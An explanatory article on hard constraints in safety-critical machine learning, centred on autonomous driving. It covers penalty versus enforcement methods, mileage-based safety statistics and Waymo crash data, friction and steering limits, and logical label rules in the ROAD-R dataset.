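# Hard constraints in safety-critical machine learning, with autonomous driving as the main case

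## What is a hard constraint on a machine-learning system?

A hard constraint is a rule that a machine-learning system's output must satisfy for every input. Machine-learning systems ordinarily come without such a guarantee. Developers fit a mathematical function, usually a neural network, to a large set of examples, test it on examples they held back, and release it if it gives good answers often enough. The released system may still produce a few terrible outputs, which hardly matters for film recommendations. But when software steers a car, flies an aircraft or balances a power grid, engineers want to exclude certain outputs altogether. Driving is the richest case because physics, traffic law and the safety of bystanders all restrict a car's actions at once.

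### The definition, and the weaker alternative

Write f for the model, x for its input (camera images, the car's present speed, a map) and f(x) for its output. In any given situation some outputs are acceptable and the rest are not. The acceptable ones make up the feasible set, C(x). A hard constraint is then the requirement

f(x) ∈ C(x) for every x.

*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024), a method for building networks that obey such rules, uses this form. The feasible set is written with an x because it usually changes with the situation. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) separates fixed sets, such as the limits of an actuator (a motor that moves part of the machine), from sets that depend on the input. A steering motor has the same maximum angle on every street, but the speed limit varies, so the feasible set for a speed command might run from 0 to 50 km/h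 on one street and from 0 to 30 km/h on the next.

Rules can also be conditional. *DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) considers rules of the form "if the input meets condition P, the output must meet condition C", such as the rule that a moving vehicle must stop if an object comes in front of it. Once P and C are precise enough for a program to test, the rule is part of a specification, the written, machine-checkable statement of what the system must satisfy. Making the vehicle rule this precise requires deciding whether a plastic bag counts as an object, how near "in front" is, and how many metres the car may use to stop.

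A soft constraint penalizes violations of a rule but does not prevent them. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers to lower a loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Developers impose a soft constraint by adding a term to the loss that grows when an output breaks the rule. In Min and Azizan's version, that term is the squared violation multiplied by a weight, λ.

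Take a street with a limit of 50 km/h and a model that learns to imitate human drivers who did 56 there. With no rule at all, the model learns to command 56. With a penalty, training looks for the speed v that minimises

(v − 56)² + λ(v − 50)²

for v above 50, and the minimum lies at v = (56 + 50λ)/(1 + λ). A weight of 1 gives 53 km/h, a weight of 9 gives 50.6, and a weight of 99 gives 50.06. No finite weight gives 50. The hard version replaces the model's raw output v by min(v, 50). A raw command of 56 becomes 50, so does a raw command of 200, and 43 stays 43.

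A developer could make the soft version obey the limit on this street by starting the penalty at 48 instead of 50, which with a weight of 9 lowers the command to 48.8. A more serious problem is that a penalty acts only on the examples in the training set. Goyal and colleagues point out that even if the penalty removes every violation there, the model can still break the rule on a new input.

In Min and Azizan's two experiments, a penalty reduced violations in one but not the other, and eliminated them in neither. In the first, networks trained on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 had to learn a function that stayed out of certain regions, and were then tested from −2 to 2. The penalised network strayed into the forbidden regions by as much as 3.70, compared with 3.16 for a network with no penalty. In the second, a simulated wheeled vehicle had to steer round two obstacles, and the penalty cut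 the largest accumulated violation from about 158 to about 7. The penalised vehicle did appear to miss the obstacles, but it broke a safety condition that was stricter than not hitting anything. Networks with built-in enforcement had zero violations in both tests, though in the second their cost score was about 8 per cent higher than the penalised network's. A later paper, *CAffNet* (2026), still lists soft-constrained networks as offering no guarantee in its comparison of methods.

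Penalties remain in use because they are easy to apply and fit almost any rule, as *DiffSlack* (2026) notes. Hard enforcement requires an extra component, either a last layer inside the network that moves the raw output into the feasible set, or a separate component outside it that checks each proposed action and replaces an unsafe one. An output can satisfy a hard constraint and still be poor, as when a car obeys the speed limit by always commanding a speed of zero.

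### The parts of a driving system

Where engineers can place a rule depends on how the system is built. For two decades the standard design was a chain of separate modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes. Suppose the ego vehicle (the car that the system controls) comes up behind a cyclist who is about to pass a parked van. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, collect raw data, and a localisation step places the car on its map. Perception uses the data to estimate what is on the road and how fast it is moving, here a stationary van 40 metres ahead and a bicycle beside the kerb. Prediction forecasts the next several seconds, in which the cyclist will probably swing out around the van. The planner chooses a path and a speed, here slowing down and staying behind until the cyclist is clear. It outputs a trajectory,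 a series of future positions with a time attached to each. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a "tactical function", which includes deciding whether to overtake and choosing the proper speed, and an "operational function", which makes the small changes in steering and braking that keep the car in its lane. These correspond roughly to the planner and control, although the regulation also classes perception as tactical and last-moment crash avoidance as operational.

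End-to-end driving replaces the chain with a single model that learns the whole task. In the simplest version, the model takes in sensor data and outputs steering angles and acceleration commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez give the example of version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, in which a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. They see the appeal of this approach in rare cases, because nobody can write a rule for every odd thing that happens on a street, but a network that has learned from millions of hours of driving may cope with many of them.

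Rules are harder to enforce on a network that goes straight from pixels to a steering angle than on a modular chain, because a rule has to refer to something in the system. In the modular chain, "stay 1.5 metres from the cyclist" refers to a position that perception has estimated and a path that the planner has proposed. The network may not contain a readable quantity that corresponds to either.

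Many systems called "end-to-end" are less opaque than that. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the term now covers designs that keep maps of occupied space, lists of objects and lanes, and even safety filters, as long as developers train the learned parts together to improve the final plan. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls these designs modular end-to-end and gives the research system UniAD as an example. Other systems skip these intermediate steps. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) cites CIL, which maps a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command directly to an action.

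Guan and colleagues also distinguish two ways of using object detection. Developers may teach a network to detect objects only because this helps it learn, and then remove the detection output before the car goes on the road, or they may keep the output while the car drives. A rule can use the output only in the second case.

### Where a rule can attach

A rule can act earliest on the labels that perception assigns. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes ROAD-R, a dataset of 22 road videos with 41 possible labels and 243 logical requirements on which labels may occur together. For instance, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and it cannot move. Researchers trained six video models that were state of the art at the time, without the requirements. Whatever confidence threshold they chose for accepting a label, at least 89% of the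 predictions broke at least one requirement.

That number is less bad than it sounds, because a prediction fails if it breaks even one of the 243 requirements, and the models are several years old. Still, it shows that ordinary training can fail to teach rules that every human driver would find too obvious to mention. Some of the human-made training labels broke the requirements too. But a rule on labels only ensures that they are consistent with each other, so a system that labels a red light as green, and only green, still passes.

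A planned trajectory provides more information for checking a rule because it specifies where the ego vehicle will be and when. A program can compare it with the map and the forecast for other road users before the car moves. Guan and colleagues write that such a program can check for collisions, departures from the drivable area, comfort and adherence to the route, and they report that trajectories have become the dominant output in end-to-end research. The check depends on an accurate list of objects, and the car must still follow the trajectory.

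Control commands are the last stop before the wheels. A cap on commanded speed or steering angle belongs here and is simple to impose. Rules about collisions are harder to express at this level, because the same command can have different consequences in different states of the vehicle: a steering angle that is harmless at walking pace can throw a car off a motorway. To turn "do not hit the obstacle" into a limit on commands, engineers need equations for how the vehicle moves. Min and Azizan's simulated vehicle used a function h of the vehicle's state that stays at or above zero only in safe states. At every moment the command had to satisfy

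dh/dt ≥ −αh,

with α a positive constant. The closer h comes to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so a vehicle that starts in a safe state never leaves the safe states. With known equations of motion, the inequality becomes a plain linear limit on the command.

### What a guarantee depends on

Min and Azizan's theorem that a vehicle "never leaves the safe states" applies to a simulated vehicle whose equations they knew exactly. Every guarantee about a physical system is likewise a conditional guarantee, meaning a proof that a rule holds if stated assumptions about the world, the sensors and the vehicle are true. Such a guarantee combines a rule, a way of enforcing it, a model of the world, and measured inputs.

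The speed cap shows how each can go wrong. Taking min(v, 50) guarantees that the commanded speed never exceeds 50, but the car may still exceed the speed limit. The rule may be wrong, because the limit on this street drops to 30 during school hours and nobody wrote that down. The enforcement may fail, because later software changes the command after the cap. The model of the world may be wrong, because it equates commanded speed with actual speed and the car is rolling down a steep hill. Or the measurement may be wrong, because a camera has misread the sign and the software has set the cap at 80, so the car speeds even though the cap is enforced correctly.

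Published methods rely on assumptions of this sort. Min and Azizan's main result requires that for every input at least one output satisfies all the constraints, and that there are no more constraints than output dimensions, counting an upper and a lower bound on the same quantity as one constraint. Goyal and colleagues prove their rules for inputs within fixed bounds, which they suggest taking from the smallest and largest values in the training data. The proof does not cover a sensor reading outside those bounds. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) says that hard constraints need accurate models and a solvable optimisation problem, and that their users must accept some over-caution.

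The guarantees are still meaningful because engineers can test the assumptions behind them. An engineer can measure on a test track whether the brakes deliver the assumed minimum deceleration, whereas nobody can tell what a network will do on a wet night by inspecting its millions of parameters.

### The operating conditions and the rules

The operational design domain of a driving system is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to work, which may exclude wet nights, for example. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes its definition from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation. The definition covers weather, geography, time of day and features of the road or traffic. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* contrasts a slow shuttle on fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists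 with a motorway system that works only on a four-lane divided road in dry conditions.

An assumption that fails for the shuttle may be safe for the motorway system, so a guarantee means little unless its domain is stated. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, if necessary by handing control back to a human. Detection depends on measurements, which can be wrong. If a temporary localisation error makes a vehicle appear to have left its domain, the European Commission's regulation, which covers cars that park themselves, lets it continue once its position is confirmed.

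The rules that apply inside the domain are physical, legal or safety rules, and a self-parking car is subject to all three kinds. Physical rules describe what the machine and the world permit. For example, the front wheels turn only so far, which limits how tightly a planned path can bend. Legal rules come from traffic law and vehicle regulation, such as the duty to give way to a passing car when leaving a parking space. Safety rules exist to prevent harm whether or not a law mentions them, and the most obvious is to keep a safe distance from people and objects. The categories can overlap, because the Commission's regulation also requires the car to "always" keep a safe distance, though it leaves the manufacturer to set the figure.

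## Why is good average performance not enough?

Driving a car for a very long time and counting the crashes is a good way to test for common events, such as dented bumpers, but a bad way to test for deaths. Deaths are so rare per mile that even a dangerous car will usually go a long way without causing one, so a low crash count is weak grounds for releasing a car without enforcing strict rules.

### How many clean hours are enough?

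Suppose that a fatal crash has probability p in any hour of driving, and that one hour does not affect the next. The chance of n hours without a fatal crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−np). If p is large, a long clean run would take a lot of luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line at luck that occurs one time in twenty, so set

e^(−np) = 0.05, which gives np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n.

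After n hours of driving without a crash, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 3/n per hour. A thousand hours without a crash therefore support only the claim that the rate is below one crash per 333 hours, which is too weak a bound to establish that a car is safe.

ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the car has broken, uses the same formula to decide when testing can stop. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) sets out the rule. The tester chooses the highest acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour per mile and divides 3 by it to get the distance the car must drive for 95% confidence. The car passes if it does nothing hazardous over that distance. If it does something hazardous enough, the developers must modify it and begin a new test. They may not keep driving until the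 average improves, because extra attempts raise the chance that an unsafe car passes.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents the driver-assistance company Mobileye's proposal to use formal rules as an alternative to mileage. Its starting point is a lemma about rare events. If an event has probability p below 0.1, the chance of never seeing it in 1/p independent trials is at least e⁻², or 13.5%. The proof takes the inequality 1 − p ≥ e^(−2p) and raises both sides to the power 1/p. The bound is loose, since (1 − p)^(1/p) is close to e⁻¹ for small p, so the real chance is about 37%. A tester who drives for as many hours as normally pass between accidents therefore has a better than one in three chance of seeing none, in which case the test cannot distinguish the car from one that never crashes.

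Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want no more than one death per billion hours of driving. They took this figure partly from aviation standards, and compare it to the probability that a wing spontaneously falls off an aircraft in mid-air. At 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. They treat that distance as enough evidence, but by their own reasoning a car exactly at the target rate would cover it without a death 37% of the time, so driving that far without a death gives only 63% confidence that a car meets the target. Reaching 95% confidence would take three times the distance, or 90 billion miles without a death.

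The paper describes its target as a thousand times better than human drivers, whom it puts at 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour. That baseline is too high. According to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. At 30 mph that is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a third of the paper's figure. Americans would have to average 91 mph to reach 10⁻⁶. The rate was similar when the paper appeared, at 1.17 in 2017. Because its baseline is too high, the paper understates the difficulty. A target a thousand times below the real human rate would require about 270 billion miles without a death.

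A year earlier, in 2016, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had published a similar calculation in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*. Starting from the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, *Driving to Safety* found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that a fleet was 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, would take 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the same hundred cars. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". Showing a 20% improvement in reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, would take only 161 million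 miles.

They also pointed out that the human benchmark changes over time. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It rose to 1.38 in 2021, and Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives the regulator's estimate for the first half of 2026 as 1.02. A fleet that is safer than human drivers in one year may not be safer than human drivers ten years later.

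### Why some miles are worth less than others

These calculations assume that the car stays the same throughout testing and that the test conditions match those it will meet in service, but neither assumption is reliable.

The car changes because developers keep updating its software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the count of miles must start again after a change to a single line of planning code, since the new line may have introduced a failure absent from the first 30 billion miles. Taken literally, this is too strict, because correcting a spelling in a passenger menu does not invalidate the safety record. But retraining a neural network can alter millions of parameters at once, and nobody can say which part of the old record still applies.

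Test conditions matter because most miles are easy. Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020), in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, observe that most of the distance in a road test contains no edge cases, meaning unsafe situations that the developers did not foresee. Suppose that a hazard appears once per million miles in a city and never on an empty motorway, and that the car mishandles it one time in twenty. If 90 million of 100 million test miles are on empty motorways and the rest are in the city, the car meets the hazard about ten times, and the testers have a 60% chance of never seeing the car mishandle it. If all 100 million miles are in the city, that chance falls below 1%.

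A network learns mostly from common situations, and its average test score mostly reflects them too, so a high score is weak evidence of how the network will handle rare ones. A better score also does not ensure that a model obeys rules, since the more accurate models tested on ROAD-R did not consistently comply better.

Simulation is the obvious way to get more miles. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 test episodes of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated traffic. It estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, more than 2,000 times its figure for human drivers. Detecting a crash rate that high does not take billions of miles. However, the tests gave the planner the true positions of surrounding objects rather than positions estimated from sensor data, so the estimate excludes crashes that faulty perception would cause.

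A deeper objection, from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, is that a simulator can predict the accident rate of one driving policy (a planner's way of choosing actions) almost perfectly and still be wrong about another. For example, a new policy might, with probability 10⁻⁸, make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the old policy never made this manoeuvre, nobody will have checked whether the simulated drivers react to it as real ones do. The simulator may then miss the crash, although such crashes alone would put the car at ten times the target accident rate. To rule this out, developers would have to validate the simulated drivers against everything a future policy might do.

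Karunakaran and colleagues propose actively searching for failures. They trained a simulated pedestrian by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and rewarded it whenever the approaching car came closer than the safe distance in Mobileye's rules. Over up to 10,000 scenarios, the pedestrian was meant to learn to walk in ways that exposed the car's weaknesses. This should take far fewer tests than waiting for failures to occur, but the proportion of failed scenarios does not directly measure failures per mile, because real pedestrians are not trained to cause them.

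### The case for counting crashes

The case for statistics is much stronger than it was in 2016. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Its *Safety Impact*, a page of crash data that the company keeps updating, reports 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 across Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is well above the 161 million miles RAND gave for detecting a 20% improvement in injuries, and the measured improvement is easier to detect because it is far larger than 20%.

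Another advantage of a crash count over a proof is that it does not depend on a model of the world. It includes the crashes that result when perception misses a cyclist, the brakes are weaker than the engineers assumed, or the written rules omit something important, even if nobody anticipated the failure.

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%. The published differences imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three serious ones where they would have had 58. If the human figures are treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85% for all injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones, which is wider because there were so few serious crashes.

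The improvement varies a good deal by type of crash:

| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes improve least, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal crash reports from all US operators of driverless cars for 2021 to 2024. In the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars ran into them. Abrupt braking by the driverless cars could produce such a ratio, but Jang found no sign of this in the reports.

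Waymo's methods come from peer-reviewed papers, though reviewers did not check each later update. The largest of these papers, by Kusano and colleagues, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covered 56.7 million miles. Jang also cites an outside analysis from 2026 by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, which found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. That reduction is smaller than Waymo's headline figures, but it covers milder crashes and is still large.

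### How fair is the comparison?

Any comparison with human drivers depends on which drivers are included. Waymo's benchmark covers everyone driving a passenger vehicle on the same kinds of road in the same areas, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo defends this choice by saying it wants to measure its effect on current road safety. Sober, attentive drivers would be harder to outperform, but nobody records how many miles they drive. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles with those for recent human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

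The injury benchmark is also partly an estimate, because many human drivers never report their crashes. Waymo raises the human figure on the assumption that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. Its confidence intervals do not include the uncertainty in that percentage, which may differ from city to city. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not apply this correction in the serious-injury comparison, but its own count there depends on police reports, and it classes a crash as "unknown" if it cannot obtain the report before publication.

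Empty cars also complicate comparisons of injury rates, since a robotaxi on its way to collect someone has no occupant to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, 66% of the human ones caused an injury, compared with 28% of the driverless ones, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag fired are also down by 82%. This suggests that empty cars affect how often a crash hurts someone more than they affect how often Waymo crashes.

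The results also apply only to Waymo's operating conditions. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars keep to city roads mapped in advance. The benchmark leaves out motorways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Conditions within a city may matter too. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), whose study Jang discusses, matched crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles by circumstances and found that the automated ones did worse at dawn and dusk and when turning. Their data mixed driverless cars with ordinary cars that had driver assistance, so it is unclear how much of this applies to Waymo.

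Finally, the 271.3 million miles combine many versions of the software. Waymo says that splitting them up would leave too little data for each version, and that studies of automatic emergency braking likewise combine several manufacturers. The total is therefore useful to a regulator or an insurer as evidence about the company's engineering over several years, but it is weaker evidence about the newest version. Waymo approves new versions through a separate process, with its own tests and acceptance criteria, and a safety case, rather than relying on mileage. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough to release.

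None of these objections comes close to accounting for an 82% reduction. So it is reasonable to claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on the city streets where Waymo operates.

### Deaths are still too rare

It is too early to make the same claim about deaths, and Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to do so. Applying each state's 2025 death rate to Waymo's miles there gives a rough estimate of about 3.4 deaths for human drivers over the same distance. A fleet as deadly as those drivers would have a 3% chance of no deaths over that distance and a 15% chance of no more than one. A record of no deaths would therefore just meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but a single death would miss it. The estimate of 3.4 could easily be far off, because the state rates include motorways and country roads.

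Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. It has three confirmed crashes in that category, and from zero to three of them could have been fatal. Human drivers would have had about three fatal crashes.

There are indirect reasons for optimism. Alcohol does not impair Waymo's software, and the company designed it to obey speed limits, so it should avoid some of the main causes of fatal crashes. Waymo's researchers also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The company's system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But human mistakes started these crashes, so the simulations could not reveal a new kind of mistake that only software makes. A rare mistake of that kind could kill people without adding much to the count of minor injuries.

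The remaining wait depends on the target. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the fleet added about 100 million in the next six months. At that pace, the 90 billion miles needed for Mobileye's 10⁻⁹ target would take 450 years. Society could accept a less strict target. Showing that a fleet kills at no more than a fifth of the current US rate would take about 1.4 billion miles without a death, or seven years at the same pace and less if the fleet keeps growing. That may be acceptable for a company already on the road, but it is useless for a developer seeking permission to start, because the evidence arrives only after the public has taken the risk.

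### What a proof leaves out

Those who defend mileage as the measure of safety argue, with good reason, that a proof covers only one property, while people die in many ways. A proof that a car keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead does not cover a pedestrian whom the cameras missed or a tyre that burst. The car could satisfy its proof on every trip and still have a high total risk, and only a count of actual harm includes every source of that risk.

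Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues separate functional safety, which concerns hardware failures and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when everything works. They write that a car with flawless electronics can still crash into everything if its decision logic is bad. Good decision logic is not enough either, because their proof about decisions assumes that the electronics work and the sensor readings are accurate.

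A low crash count does not show that a car obeys any particular rule. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses while the company was publishing low crash rates. A hard constraint can rule out a specified act before it has ever happened, provided its assumptions hold.

Mobileye's proposal therefore applies proof to planning, where other drivers' reactions make testing difficult, and statistics to sensing, where engineers can compare recorded data with the truth offline. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that about 10⁵ hours of recordings would then be enough, instead of 10⁹. Fewer hours are needed because at least two independent sensing systems can detect any object. If each system fails at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour at a rate of about 10⁻⁹. By the 3/n rule, confirming the rate for each system takes about 10⁵ hours.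 Independence is an assumption, though, and thick fog can make a camera and a lidar fail at the same time.

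## What makes a rule fit for strict enforcement, and which physical facts qualify?

Engineers cannot turn every sensible rule into a hard constraint. A candidate rule has to pass four tests.

A rule fit for strict enforcement must hold without exception within the operational design domain. If a rule is right 999 times in 1,000, software that always enforces it will cause a mistake the one time it is wrong. The system must also be able to check the rule from data it has. A car can compare its speed with a limit of 50 km/h, but no sensor can measure whether it is about to startle a pedestrian. At least one output must always satisfy the rule together with every other hard constraint, or the software will sometimes have no valid output to return. Enforcement must also finish in time. A planner that issues ten trajectories a second cannot use a correction that takes a full second.

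Facts of physics and logic seem the safest candidates for strict enforcement because they have no exceptions. They need enforcing because a planner can propose a trajectory that the car cannot follow. If the planned path bends more tightly than the front wheels can turn, the car will run wide of it, and the collision check will have covered a path the car never takes. Other checks are therefore of little use unless the plan is physically possible.

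### Steering, braking and grip

A limit on steering angle passes all four tests easily. For a car with a distance L between its axles and its front wheels at an angle δ, the turning radius at low speed is about L/tan δ. With 2.8 metres between the axles and a mechanical stop at 35 degrees, the tightest radius is about 4 metres. The wheels can never turn past the stop, software can compute the radius of any planned path, and at least one steering angle is always allowed. Enforcement also takes almost no time. Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025) note in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* that standard functions at the end of a network can keep an output between two fixed bounds by clipping or squashing it.

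Enforcing a limit on how fast the steering can change also requires measuring the current steering angle. If the wheels turn at no more than 30 degrees per second and the system sends a command every tenth of a second, the next angle must be within 3 degrees of the current one.

Grip is harder, because a tyre has a single supply of friction for braking, accelerating and turning. To a good approximation,

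a_x² + a_y² ≤ (μg)²,

where a_x is the acceleration or braking along the road, a_y is the sideways acceleration, g is 9.81 m/s², and μ is the friction coefficient, roughly 0.8 on a dry road, 0.5 on a wet one and 0.1 on ice. In a bend of radius R at speed v, the sideways acceleration is v²/R.

A car travelling at 50 km/h through a bend with a radius of 40 metres needs 4.8 m/s² for turning alone. On a dry road the tyres can supply 7.8 in total, which leaves 6.2 for braking. On a wet road they can supply 4.9, which leaves 0.9, so the car can follow the bend but can barely slow down in it. Separate caps on braking and turning would not capture this shared limit. On the dry road, a command to brake at 6 m/s² while turning at 6 m/s² satisfies a cap of 7.8 on each, but together they require 8.5.

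The law of friction has no exceptions that matter here, and a computer can evaluate the inequality in microseconds. But the car has to estimate the friction coefficient μ from the weather, the temperature and small differences in wheel speed, and the clearest evidence arrives when the tyres start to slide. The rule can also leave the car with no acceptable output. On ice, the tyres supply about 1 m/s² and the bend still requires 4.8 m/s², so no combination of steering and braking keeps the car in its lane. To avoid this, the planner has to apply the rule before the bend, when it chooses the speed.

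Engineers can deal with the unknown μ by assuming a low value. With μ at 0.3, the car would enter the same bend at no more than 39 km/h, which adds a few seconds to the trip on a sunny day. But using the same low value to cap emergency braking would be dangerous. If a child ran into a dry road, the software would limit braking to 2.9 m/s² when the tyres could deliver 7.8 m/s². So a low estimate of grip makes sense for choosing a speed in advance, but an emergency stop should use all the available grip and leave the anti-lock brakes to control the sliding.

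### Logical rules on labels

A program can check logical facts from the model's output alone, without needing unknown physical quantities. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues introduced the first public driving dataset with rules of this kind in *ROAD-R* (2022). The dataset, also called ROAD-R, has 22 videos of about eight minutes each. Annotators drew boxes around road users and traffic lights and gave each box some of 41 labels: 10 kinds of agent, such as pedestrian or bus, 19 actions, such as overtaking or showing a red light, and 12 locations, such as a junction or the left pavement.

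The 243 rules use propositional logic, which joins simple statements with "and", "or" and "not". 214 rules prevent two labels, such as red and green, from applying together. Another 27 tie one label to a list of others. For example, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The remaining two require every box to have an agent, and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. The 41 labels have 2⁴¹ possible combinations, or about 2.2 trillion, and the rules allow 4,985,868 of them, roughly one in 441,000.

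The authors wrote a list of rules by hand, removed those that followed from others, and kept only those that every human-made label in the dataset satisfied. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians do not always do so. The rule is reasonable for pedestrians, but enforcing it in a detector would be dangerous. If someone crossed in the middle of a block, the software would have to report a crossing that was not there, report that the person was not crossing, or fail to report a pedestrian at all. Giunchiglia and colleagues' 2023 paper mentions that in March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any designated crossing.

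Checking rules against human labels is a sensible way to look for exceptions, but three hours of annotated video cannot establish that a rule has none on the road. The check can also reject true rules. The rule "it is not possible to both move towards and move away" is plainly true, but it was dropped because annotators had made mistakes that broke it. Other rules survived only because of how people applied the labels. One is that a cyclist cannot brake. Cyclists do brake, but the dataset's definition of braking mentions lit brake lights. Another is that a red traffic light cannot be amber, although British lights show red and amber together just before they turn green. Software that enforced this rule in Britain would have to ignore one of the two lit lamps.

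Almost every prediction by the six detectors trained on ROAD-R broke at least one rule. The share was lowest, at about 90%, when a detector accepted any label with a confidence above 0.1, and it reached 99% at a threshold of 0.9. Many of these failures were probably missing labels rather than contradictions. A higher threshold leaves fewer labels that could contradict each other, yet more predictions broke a rule. Most predictions broke about two rules, and a box with no labels breaks exactly two, the ones that require an agent and a location. But all six detectors also labelled at least one traffic light both red and green. In one example, a detector labelled a light red and, one frame later, both red and green.

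Frame mean average precision, or f-mAP, measures the detectors' accuracy. A detected box matches a human-drawn one if the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover. This ratio is called intersection over union, or IoU, so the score is written "f-mAP at IoU 0.5". For each label, average precision rewards a detector for finding the right boxes and giving them higher confidence than false ones. The f-mAP is the average over all labels, and a perfect score is 100. The best detector, RCGRU, scored 30.78 and the weakest, C2D, scored 27.57, yet RCGRU broke the rules more often than C2D.

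### Penalising violations and repairing them

Giunchiglia and colleagues tried two remedies. One, the "constrained loss", is a soft constraint. Training works with confidences between 0 and 1, so the penalty for breaking a rule uses degrees of truth instead of true and false. Suppose a detector gives "red" 0.8 and "green" 0.7. Then "not red" is true to degree 0.2 and "not green" to degree 0.3. Łukasiewicz logic, one of the three versions, adds these degrees and caps the sum at 1, so the rule "not red or not green" is true to degree 0.5. This is 0.5 short of fully true, so the loss increases by 0.5 times a weight.

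This penalty can be zero even when a prediction breaks the rule. If each colour scores 0.45, the two degrees of 0.55 add up to more than 1, so there is no penalty. A threshold of 0.4 would still accept both labels. In the experiments, none of the three versions significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke the rules.

The "constrained output" is a hard constraint. After the detector makes its prediction, a solver searches for the changes that satisfy all 243 rules with the lowest total penalty. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the detector gives "red" 0.9 and "green" 0.6. If every change carries the same penalty, nothing favours deleting "green" over "red". Equal penalties lowered the accuracy of all six detectors. A better method sets the penalty for deleting a label to the label's average precision multiplied by the detector's confidence in it. If the detector is equally reliable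 on both colours, deleting "green" then has the lower penalty, so the software lowers the confidence for "green" to 0.499, just under the threshold. With the best choice of threshold, this method did not reduce the accuracy of any detector.

The correction passes the feasibility and time tests. An acceptable label set always exists, because the same 4,985,868 sets are allowed whatever the camera records. Finding the optimal correction is a type of problem that no known method solves quickly in every case, but here the solver took about a millisecond at most.

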